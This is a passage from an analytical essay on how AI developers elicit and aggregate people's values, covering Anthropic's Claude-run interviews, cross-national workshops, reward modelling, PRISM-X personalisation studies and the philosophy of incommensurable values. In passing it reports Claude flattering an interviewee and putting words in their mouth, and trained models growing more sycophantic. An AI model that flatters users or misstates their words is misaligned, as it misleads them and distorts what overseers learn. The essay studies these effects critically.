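Anthropic recorded several concerns for each person but only one main wish. It explains that people tended to express several distinct worries, but people usually also want more than one thing. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, most often unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% raised none.

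The one-wish rule has a large effect. Half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview, but only 11.1% had it as their main wish. For learning, the figures were 33% and 8.4%. The two figures measure different things, since many people were describing benefits they already had. Still, something that everyone wanted second most would score zero under this rule.

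Claude also had to decide which of a participant's wishes was the main one. In the complete transcript, the participant wanted help with small tasks so they could concentrate on deeper work and, through that, be "the conductor of the symphony". This answer could be classified as life management, professional excellence or creative expression, and Claude never asked the participant to rank the three. Follow-up questions make the choice harder, because people often start by talking about work and end up talking about its purpose.

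The ranking of the results also depends on whether categories are merged. The largest single category is about work, but Anthropic also combined life management, time freedom and financial independence into "making room for life", which covers about a third of people, more than the quarter who wanted better work. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* concluded that people wanted time most of all.

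Suppose the woman by the river asks for an AI that does her paperwork so that she can visit the river more often. Claude can ask why, and she can explain that the river is her relative. Her wish then goes under "time freedom", which includes both time with family and time for hobbies, so the category is the same whether Claude understood her visits as family time or as a hobby.

### How far to trust the sorting

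With 80,508 interviews, chance variation in the percentages is tiny, and errors in how Claude sorted the interviews matter much more. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often human coders agreed with Claude, and it leaves the details of its methods to an appendix. Staff checked the published quotes by hand, but only for details that might identify someone. In their much smaller German study, Wuttke and colleagues had two trained researchers code interview material to validate the machine's coding.

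Results also depend on definitions. The share of people worried about unreliability was 26.7% in a count of concerns, but 37% in a count of harms mentioned anywhere in the interview.

In a second analysis, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks. It also rated how AI had changed their productivity, on a scale where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly more productive. The average was 5.1, excluding the 42% of people who gave no clear indication. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that only Anthropic reviewed this work.

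Anthropic's economists warn that Claude's inferences from the 80,000 open-ended interviews could be wrong, and that the figures depend on what people happened to mention. They recommend checking the results with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

### A company's model and its own users

Claude chose the follow-up questions, sorted the answers and picked out representative quotes. If Claude lacks a concept, it may not ask about it during the interview or recognise it afterwards, and a second pass by the same model is unlikely to reveal the gap.

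People at Anthropic also shape what Claude looks for. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier test with 1,250 professionals. Researchers wrote their goals and hypotheses into Claude's instructions, then edited the questions Claude drafted. Anthropic released the transcripts, so anyone who distrusts its categories can apply other categories.

The complete transcript from December shows how an interviewer can influence a conversation. The participant used the word "conductor" once, and Claude then used it six times, including in its summary of what the participant valued. Claude also called the participant's remarks "beautifully articulated" and "a profound insight". When the participant described being in a bad mental state for a few days after a chatbot encouraged them to keep spiralling, Claude replied that they had lost their "sense of self", which they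 had not said. A classifier run on the whole conversation processes Claude's paraphrases along with the participant's words.

The participant told that story about the chatbot only when Claude asked if there was anything to add. They had concluded from the experience that talking to a language model is more like talking to yourself than to an intelligent partner. This is a claim about what kind of thing an AI is, which none of the earlier questions had covered. That is a good reason to end every interview by asking if there is anything to add, and also a reason to make interviews long, though one transcript from a person who builds technology for a living can't show how often this happens.

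The 80,508 participants probably include few of the people who most distrust AI companies, since all of them already used Claude and chose to spend ten to fifteen minutes talking about AI with Anthropic's chatbot. Around the same time, Anthropic (2026) ran an ordinary survey, the *Anthropic Public Record*, of 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

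The two studies also differ on what people worry about. In the survey, which showed respondents a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were worried about job loss. In the interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy. The list must explain part of this gap. Differences between the samples probably contribute too, since 54% of the Americans who used AI every day at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all.

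Anthropic says in its privacy notice for the December interviews that it will use the answers for research and to improve its models and services. The results it has described so far are mainly new research questions, such as whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

### Accessibility in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

Discussion groups are much slower. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 76 people in July and August 2024 (30 in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany). The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan. The project is unrelated to CIP's Global Dialogues, despite the similar name.

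Participants sat in 14 groups, each with a trained facilitator. After trying some AI tools, each group chose to discuss education, public services or the arts, and received a question on that topic, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The group wrote possible consequences on sticky notes, then the consequences of those consequences, and voted on which to discuss. Members judged how likely and how serious these were, agreed on an aim for society, and worked backwards to the measures needed to achieve it.

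Researchers in each country coded their own groups' worksheets, using the facilitators' notes for context. The three teams then merged their codes in an online workshop, taking care to keep any that were strong in only one country. They produced seven requirements that AI must meet to be valuable to society, six types of measure, and recommendations for governments, companies and others.

Accessibility had the broadest support, with 11 of the 14 groups raising it, but Hohendanner and colleagues found that people meant different things by it. Groups in Japan and Germany concentrated on whether people had the skills to use AI, and the Japanese participants were especially concerned about inequality between people with and without those skills. Groups in Nigeria were mostly concerned with the price of AI tools, unreliable internet and the cost of bringing AI into schools, although the German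 groups' requirements also included affordability and hardware.

Nearly everyone would have agreed with a survey item asking whether AI should be accessible, so the responses would not have shown these differences. It is less clear whether this is a category difference. A Nigerian student who needs a cheaper data plan and a Japanese pensioner who needs lessons both want to be able to use AI, but they face different obstacles. They would probably understand each other's problem quickly, whereas the woman by the river would have to explain much more to the company that wants to dam it.

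All five Nigerian groups wanted to make people more aware of generative AI and encourage its use, a requirement that no group in Japan or Germany had. The rule about keeping national codes preserved this difference.

However, one of the sharpest contrasts between countries came from a fixed item. In a questionnaire after the discussions, participants marked the institutions they trusted most to make AI safe. AI companies came first in Nigeria, with 72%, while an international institute run by experts came first in Germany (74%) and Japan (70%).

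### What facilitators and questions do to a group

Human facilitators influence people too, and they may be harder to standardise than a chatbot. Hohendanner and colleagues gave theirs two hours of training and a written guide, and told them to share out speaking time. Participants rated how well the group's results reflected their own views at between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 in the three countries. This is a useful check, and Anthropic could have asked its interviewees a similar question about their assigned wish. But participants gave these ratings before the researchers merged the worksheets into a common list, so the ratings don't show whether participants would recognise their views in that list.

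The organisers' questions may have influenced the discussions more than the facilitators did. Every group included AI in its desirable future, which the researchers find noteworthy because the instructions allowed groups to leave it out. But each of the three opening questions asked people to imagine that AI was already established in schools, public offices or the arts. The participants were also volunteers with an interest in AI, and 54 of the 76 had a bachelor's degree. A larger sample would not remove any effect of the opening questions. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) reports that the series has since grown to 284 people in six countries.

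*STELA* (2024) started from responses written by language models. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues discussed these with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, and drew up norms for AI from what people said. A concrete response gives people something to object to, which helps with the problem CIP had when its small groups started from abstract values. It also ties the discussion to what a model has already written.

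*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) describes five-hour workshops that Latin American researchers ran in Spanish in Argentina and Peru. Participants spent the first half talking about healthcare as they knew it, before the organisers introduced conversational AI. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people keep a diary of times when an AI did something they thought was wrong, then discuss in small groups which values were at stake. The participants supply the cases, but researchers still decide that the subject is misaligned AI.

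*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) also lets participants do part of the sorting. It draws on workshops in the Latin American feminist technology movement, and has community members label data together while they discuss what the labels should mean. In most of the projects above, someone else categorizes what participants say.

The clearest case of people setting their own terms is the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. Its 2020 position paper came out of two workshops in Hawaii, with participants from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. One of their starting questions was what relationship they should have with AI, from an Indigenous perspective. *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an earlier essay by some of those involved, considered bringing AI into the circle of non-human relatives. The magic-wand question is unlikely to lead anyone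 to that idea, since it treats AI as something that helps you. The group published guidelines, essays, artworks and descriptions of prototypes, and insisted that there is no single Indigenous perspective.

### Length, language or the question

Longer answers alone probably don't explain why category differences appear in some of these projects. In a pilot for *AInterviewer* (2026), an AI interviewer got more text from people than human interviewers did, but the answers were no more specific. Anthropic's interviews contained category differences, and longer answers must have helped, but the differences are visible only because people read the quotes or looked inside the nine categories.

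A Korean speaker may find it easier to explain a duty to parents in Korean, and researchers from the same country are more likely to recognise it. But differences in results between countries in the Global AI Dialogues can't be confidently attributed to language, because the research team, the local news stories that groups read and sometimes the length of the workshop also varied.

The choice of question seems to influence answers the most. When Anthropic asked its users about help "in your life", wishes for society as a whole came to 9.4%. When its American survey asked people to pick three hopes for AI from a list, 48% included curing diseases. This comparison is only suggestive, because the people and the question formats were different. The evidence from the Indigenous working group is also only suggestive, because its members included scholars and artists who had thought about these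 matters for years and might have raised them whatever the question. A fairer test would ask half the participants from a single community the magic-wand question and the other half a question the community had written, with the same interviewer and the same amount of time.

Even if community-written questions turn out to work best, developers may struggle to use the answers. The requirements in the Global AI Dialogues cover 25 specific points, 17 of which the researchers class as societal, such as support for people who lose their jobs. The technical ones include energy efficiency and data protection. Only the demand for accurate and unbiased output directly concerns what a chatbot should say. Training a chatbot can't meet demands such as cheaper mobile data.

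A developer could still use what the groups meant by accessibility. If a head teacher in Nigeria asks how to make AI accessible to pupils, a good answer should address connection costs, not just recommend a training course. Someone would have to write a test for this and decide how much weight to give the three Nigerian groups that raised the subject.

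## What training and personalisation do with people's own words

Developers must decide how much weight to give a group's view, because the usual training methods turn everyone's judgements into numbers. Either people compare responses themselves or a model compares them using a constitution. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

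This adjustment needs a single number for each response. If a response had separate scores for honesty and kindness, the software could not determine whether a kinder but less honest response was an improvement until someone set the relative weight of the two scores.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians, which links people's choices to rewards:

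P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being the one people choose, and a gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share P of people choose A, the best-fitting gap is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the river example, suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the village should accept a dam in exchange for a larger wetland. Response A advises negotiating for a better wetland, and response B advises refusing. Of the people who compare them, 60% prefer A because they think a good enough wetland would be worth it. The other 40% prefer B because the river is their relative. The reward gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if nobody thought of the river as a relative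 and everyone mildly preferred A, choosing it six times out of ten.

Training the chatbot can magnify this gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly the chatbot pursues reward. If the two responses were equally likely before training, a β of 1 makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, and a β of 5 makes it 7.6 times as likely. In the second case, B makes up only 12% of answers, although 40% of people preferred it.

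When there are more than two responses, a flexible enough reward model trained on enough data ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applies this result to people who differ in ways the training data do not record. Halpern and colleagues note a classic criticism that the rule can favour bland answers that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

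A reward model can still reflect a category difference in a single number, because it scores each response using the whole conversation. If the user mentions that the river is her relative, the model can learn to give higher scores to responses that respect this, provided the training data contain such comparisons. Her view is lost if she never gets to mention it, or if none of the responses people compared expressed it.

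### What a 60–40 split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish several very different populations. Here are three that all produce a 60–40 split and a reward gap of 0.41:

| Population | Would give a different answer the second time | Would decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 48% | 0% |
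| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% accept neither and pick at random | 40% | 80% |

In the third population, four people in five reject the comparison, but the training data still show a majority for A. A developer could cheaply tell the populations apart by asking some people in a small sample the same question twice and letting others decline to choose. But the developer wouldn't know why someone refused. In the mathematics, ties, refusals and responses that a person cannot compare all count as the same answer, much like the World Values Survey's code for "other".

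### PRISM participants return after two years

Preference data are more informative if they record who made each choice, as PRISM does. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave, then rated responses from 21 models. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited the participants back to test models trained on those ratings, and 530 took part (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

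Each participant talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers trained a second copy on all participants' pooled PRISM ratings. They trained a third on the same ratings, but also learned a set of numbers for each participant, which the software places in front of that person's messages. The fourth had no extra training, but its prompt described the participant in words.

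The researchers trained the two models with direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. It puts the chatbot's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward for a response is how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it than it was before training.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the unmodified model |
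|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but personalisation added little. The personalised model's average rating was about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, and after full conversations there was no significant difference in how often people ranked each model first. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training a model on people with contradictory preferences might make it worse for each of them, but it did not. One explanation they suggest is that people's preferences have a lot in common. Another is that people reveal a good deal about themselves in what they ask, so a pooled model may already adapt to them without knowing who they are.

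The model with a description in its prompt did worse than the one given no information about the user. The prompts never contained people's instructions as they had written them, so this is only indirect evidence about free text. Some prompts included only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For the others, GPT-4o had condensed a person's demographics, written wishes, past conversations and ratings into a short profile. Models prompted with these profiles received an average rating of 59, roughly level with the unmodified model, compared with 52 for demographics alone. The prompted models also wrote the shortest replies, and people strongly preferred longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice.

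Kirk and colleagues used small open models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. They are probably right, though size alone may not be enough. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge which response suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

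In another part of the study, GPT-4o did get people's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. It role-played each participant, read the four conversations that person had had, and ranked the models. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time, so 100% was not realistic. But a judge who knew nothing about the participants might also beat 25% by picking the most detailed conversation, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped.

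### How stable people's instructions are

To check whether people's instructions were out of date, Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over those two years, the share of returning participants who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When invited to edit the text, 46.8% changed something. The average edit was 121 characters among those who made one, or about 57 across all participants.

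Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but 121 characters is about a sentence, and they had asked people for only two to five. Character counts are also a crude measure of a change of mind, since deleting the three letters of "not" can reverse an instruction. GPT-5.4 sorted the edits by type, and the types included adding exceptions to a rule and replacing one rule with another. It is also easy to agree with your own words when a researcher shows them to you, so a stricter test would have asked people to write new instructions before they saw the old ones.

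Still, this is decent evidence that people did not just make up their instructions on the spot to fill in the text box. Only one of the 20 topics found in the texts, the wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. Participants also liked the idea of an AI that learns from instructions they write themselves. They rated its acceptability at about 76 out of 100, compared with 61 for an AI that uses their demographics and 36 for one that tracks their facial expressions or eye movements.

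### What people ask for and what they reward

Researchers distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want from AI in general, and contextual preferences, which are how they rate particular responses. Training on ratings uses only contextual preferences, and PRISM-X shows a possible consequence of this.

GPT-5.4 scored the models' responses on several traits from 1 to 10. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the two without extra training on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a friend and claiming to share the user's experiences. These increases are modest, but participants gave higher ratings to responses that showed more of either trait. Ratings were about 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, after adjusting for length and the other traits.

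None of the 20 topics in people's written instructions is about being flattered or agreed with. Several are about honesty, factual accuracy and impartiality. Another is about whether an AI should seem human, and includes requests in particular that it not pretend to be a person. People who ask for that have a view about what an AI is, and training on everyone's ratings made the models slightly more likely to go against that view. The published averages do not show whether the people who objected to human-like AI also gave it high ratings. Kirk and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could check.

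It isn't obvious whether people's written instructions or their ratings should take priority when the two conflict. A person can sincerely want honesty and still enjoy being told that they are right, and few people would think to write "please don't flatter me" before seeing a chatbot do it. But most participants still stood by their instructions two years later, whereas a rating records a reaction to one conversation. A developer who trains only on ratings gives priority to those reactions, perhaps without realising it.

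### Sliders, requests and length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two kinds of preference in the original PRISM data, using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. Before any conversation, participants used sliders, which are fixed items, to rate how much seven qualities of an AI's responses mattered to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They also commented on each conversation in their own words.

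The researchers used software to measure 12 features of each response, then looked at which features went with higher ratings when several models answered the same prompt. Length had the strongest link to ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, although none of the sliders mentioned length.

People's relative priorities on the sliders did not predict how much weight they gave such features. Participants who cared more about safety, for instance, did not reward phrases of caution more than others did. Some of the measures were crude, so this doesn't show that the sliders were worthless. The software judged how factual and informative a response was by counting numbers and capitalised words. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a different measure, based on how other participants had perceived each model. People who cared more about a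 quality tended to give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it.

Written comments predicted how much weight people gave to length in their ratings, which the sliders could not. People who had asked for shorter answers gave it less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. This is a success for free text, because nobody had thought to ask about length. But a slider for length might have worked just as well, so the advantage may come from the comments being specific rather than from their being in people's own words.

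The researchers then tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model that knew nothing about individuals was right 65.8% of the time. They added various kinds of personal information to it:

| Added to the prediction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Requests in the person's other comments | +0.13 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06, within the margin of error |
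| Slider priorities, best version | +0.02, within the margin of error |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points means about one more correct prediction in every 770, while the better pooled model got about one more right in every 90. A company that wants higher ratings would clearly do better to improve the pooled model.

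Chen and colleagues used the written wishes only to measure how similar each response was to the text, so the wishes had little chance to help. A response that says "as a human, I understand" may look quite similar to the instruction "never pretend to be human", even though it breaks that instruction. Their result therefore does not show what a model could do by reading the instructions and following them.

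### Shared preferences or missing choices

The small gains from personalisation could mean that people want much the same from a chatbot, even when they describe it differently. Or people may differ in ways that ratings of a few short responses cannot show. PRISM's models had instructions to answer in under 50 words, which left little room to discuss, for example, what a river means to someone.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that preferences are shared. The researchers split each person's reward for a response into a part common to everyone and a personal correction, then tested whether the corrections helped predict new choices. They found no reliable benefit in PRISM or in Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta in which the people they studied had typically made 225 comparisons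 each. The method can detect differences when they exist. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 83% when the researchers altered the PRISM data so that two invented groups wanted opposite things.

This makes it unlikely that PRISM contains large, consistent differences that earlier researchers overlooked. But Eldagla and colleagues say they could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the data encode differently. The common part also predicted only 63% of PRISM choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what people chose therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may reflect differences between them that nobody has measured yet.

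Chen and colleagues found signs of such differences. Their estimates imply people vary a lot in how much they like long answers. If that variation follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter ones. But with about six conversations per person, the researchers could not tell who those people were. When they simulated a population with real differences of this size, individual estimates were almost as unreliable as in the actual data, so a failure to personalise is weak evidence that people are alike.

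The evidence for missing choices comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with responses chosen to express different values. For example, "I'm struggling with a loss" might get a religious reply or a secular one. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, and were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression. If four models all give secular condolences, a religious person can only indicate which secular reply they prefer.

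Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the responses on offer affect how well a model learns a preference. They had GPT-4o choose responses to PRISM's prompts as if it held a particular value, such as respect for tradition. Models trained on choices between PRISM's original responses barely learned the value. When the researchers instead had one model write four responses with diverse values, models trained on choices between those responses beat their untrained versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

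However, Meta used this technique to write the responses in Community Alignment, and Eldagla and colleagues again found no benefit from personal corrections on that dataset. If a lack of variety were the whole problem, personalisation should have worked better there. The result counts against that explanation, but it isn't decisive because the test covered only English-language data and a single small reward model.

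On balance, the studies suggest that people reward many of the same things in ordinary conversations with chatbots, such as detail, relevance and some flattery. They provide much less evidence about differences in kind. Zhang and colleagues varied values along two dimensions that researchers had derived from the World Values Survey, so they were looking for differences that fixed items can already detect. None of the studies checked whether a person who describes an unusual category, such as a river that is a relative, prefers responses that respect that category.

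Researchers could start by using PRISM's written instructions to test whether what people ask of an AI predicts which replies they choose. They would show every participant two replies that are equally long, warm and useful, only one of which claims to have shared the user's experience. They would then compare the choices of people who wrote that an AI must not pretend to be human with everyone else's. If the two groups chose alike, a developer could learn little from the instruction about which replies those people prefer. A difference between the groups would give the developer a reason to personalise, because training on everyone's pooled choices would average that difference out.

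## Whether values can be combined without a common scale

Training on pooled choices averages out people's differences because it puts all their judgements on one scale. There is a simple argument that any AI serving a large public has to work this way:

1. A model can respond to a request in only one way at a time.
2. If its response is to reflect everyone's values, developers have to know which response is best overall.
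3. Finding the best response overall means weighing different values against each other, which requires a common scale.

If the argument is sound, people who share an AI must have their values put on a common scale, and no amount of careful questioning or sorting can avoid this. The view of the woman who regards the river as her relative could then count only as one consideration to be weighed against others, although she objects to weighing a relative against anything.

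### Choosing without a common measure

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some options are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it the better choice, and that seems wrong.

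Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they are still comparable. She adds a fourth relation, called being "on a par", and thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. To show that the two are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She thinks a small difference in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

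Several philosophers have objected to this argument. It looks rather like the old argument that one grain of sand must be a heap, because removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Others, including John Broome, attribute the whole difficulty to vagueness in words like "better".

Developers can leave that dispute open if a justified choice requires only that no available option is better, a view the encyclopedia links to the economist Amartya Sen. A developer could then discard every response that does worse than some other response by everybody's values, and use any that remain, without saying how much one value is worth in terms of another.

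But many options may remain. Suppose the woman's village can refuse the dam, accept it, or accept a smaller one. Refusing is best for the river, and the full dam is best for the water supply. The smaller dam is second best for both, and Sen's test allows all three. Isaac Levi, whose view appears in an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, proposed a stricter test that excludes the smaller dam, because an option has to be the best in at least one respect. This seems too strict when a compromise is only slightly worse than the best option in each respect. Still, it points to a risk in looking for common ground. The smaller dam could easily win as everyone's second choice, even though the woman would still see it as a dam across her relative.

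### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

Another of Raz's examples is closer to the river case. Someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. Raz claims that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he doesn't think they are. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. That is a problem for a theory of value, but less of one for an AI project, whose developers mainly need to know which conventions people live by.

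Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994) examines a real dispute of this kind, over a plan to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have forced the Yavapai people off their land at Fort McDowell.

Government analysts gave that land a price in a benefit-cost analysis, gave it a weight summarising the effects on the tribe in a social analysis, and made it one component of a preference function in an assessment of public values. The weight in the social analysis was large, so the analysts did not simply dismiss the land's significance. But for the Yavapai, putting a figure on the land's value was, in Espeland's words, "a contradiction of that value". Some officials and politicians thought the tribe's refusal to name a price was a bargaining tactic.

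The analysis also compared only future consequences, so it could not take the past into account. Theodore Roosevelt had promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them from their land again. One man asked where in all the studies it said that you shouldn't break a promise.

The Yavapai gave the study's researchers long interviews and let them attend community events, but they also campaigned outside the process, including with a protest march. In 1981 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, decided not to build the dam.

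Their case shows that people can refuse to compare and still take part in a decision. In effect, the Yavapai contributed the constraint that nobody should flood this land, which a decision-maker can respect without knowing what the land is worth. A constraint can also describe someone's values more accurately than an enormous weight would, because the woman by the river can rule out a dam and still go fishing.

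Constraints can conflict, though. If a town downstream insists that nobody may leave its children exposed to floods, and only a dam would protect them, no option satisfies both the town and the woman.

### One word for two things

The Yavapai and the government at least agreed on which land they were arguing about. Some anthropologists think such agreement can be an illusion. Arturo Escobar argues that there is a "pluriverse" of many connected worlds that nobody can reduce to one, rather than a single world that different cultures interpret differently. If he is right, whoever writes a survey item about "the environment" has already taken a side before anyone answers it.

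Viveiros de Castro (2004), in *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, gives a more precise account, based on ideas found across indigenous America. In these traditions, jaguars see themselves as people and drink what they regard as manioc beer, which humans see as blood. Jaguars and humans share the concept of beer, as the proper drink of people, but apply it to different things. Viveiros de Castro calls this an equivocation. He thinks neither side is wrong about its own beer, but that it would be an error to assume both must mean the same thing.

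He also gives the example of Milton Nascimento, a Brazilian musician whom the Cashinahua people kept calling *txai* when he visited them. Nascimento chose the word as an album title because he thought it meant "brother". It is closer to "brother-in-law", and the Cashinahua can use it for outsiders and even enemies. A project that translated *txai* as "brother" would keep the word's warmth but lose the social distance it implies.

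Another of his examples shows how a careful reader can miss a category difference. According to the myths of the Shokleng, a people in Brazil, their ancestors carved the first jaguars and tapirs from wood and gave them spots and stripes, the marks of Shokleng ceremonial groups. The anthropologist Greg Urban interpreted this as a metaphor for creating a community. Viveiros de Castro, who admires Urban's book, objects that calling it a metaphor avoids any direct clash between the Shokleng account of nature and the anthropologist's own.

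A language model could easily do the same. If asked to summarise "The river is my relative", it might write that the participant feels a deep connection to the river. That turns a claim about the river into a claim about her feelings, even though it looks like a fair paraphrase.

These examples are a good argument against careless sorting and merging, but they don't show that comparison is impossible. Viveiros de Castro doesn't believe it is, and he thinks only incommensurable things are worth comparing. He wants translators to let foreign concepts change the language they are translated into. For an AI project, that could mean adding a category to the codebook when an answer doesn't fit the existing ones, instead of choosing the nearest one.

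The claim about separate worlds is harder to apply to a dispute over a dam. The woman and the company disagree about what the river is, but they agree on where the dam would stand and how far the water would rise, which is enough for one decision to affect them both.

### If nobody compares

A company will train its model whether or not the public has agreed on how to rank its values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that training teams at large companies currently decide what models should aim for, and that the companies are uneasy about this. If the people a project consults refuse to compare their values, training teams will keep making that decision. Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, left trade-offs between the public's principles to the model.

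This is a strong reply, but it applies only where one output has to serve everybody. In conversation, a model can respond differently to different people. It could discuss the dam with the woman as a harm to a relative and with an engineer as a question of flow rates, if it had learned to recognise both. But with a planning report, or a permit application filed by an AI agent, the woman and the engineer have to live with the same result.

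Even then, nobody has to price the river. The woman can put refusal first, the smaller dam second and the full dam last without saying what the river is worth. The difficulty comes when a project combines her ranking with other people's. Here are three invented groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the river as a relative | No dam | Smaller dam | Full dam |
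| Wants a secure water supply | Smaller dam | Full dam | No dam |
| Thinks a small dam wastes money | Full dam | No dam | Smaller dam |

Two of the three groups prefer no dam to the smaller dam, two prefer the smaller dam to the full one, and two prefer the full dam to none, so every option loses to another by majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that, with three or more options, no method that uses only rankings can always produce a consistent result while also meeting a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the outcome. Scores on a common scale can avoid this problem, but then somebody has to decide that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

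Giving up the common scale therefore has a drawback, though one that is common in elections. Rankings also leave out reasons, so a model trained on them would have no information about whether the woman might accept a wetland somewhere else.

Courts have long had to decide cases in which values lack a common scale. *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, a legal article, separates two problems. Sometimes no suitable metric exists, and a court can construct one. At other times a person is committed to not comparing two things, even if a metric exists. The article argues that courts should acknowledge such commitments when a procedural justification exists. Projects on AI values rarely give people a hearing where they could raise such commitments.

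Discussion is another option. *Realms of Value* (2006), a study of a conflict over public land in Utah, proposes it as a way to consider different kinds of value without a common metric, though the study acknowledges theoretical and practical difficulties. Several recent methods use language models to organise something similar for large numbers of people.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, call their method moral graph elicitation. It asks people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation, instead of how much each value matters. It has four stages:

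1. A participant chooses a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says what the chatbot should take into account. GPT-4 then asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices.
2. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until it is right.
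3. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
4. If most participants agree, software adds a link from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies, such as "When advising someone in distress".

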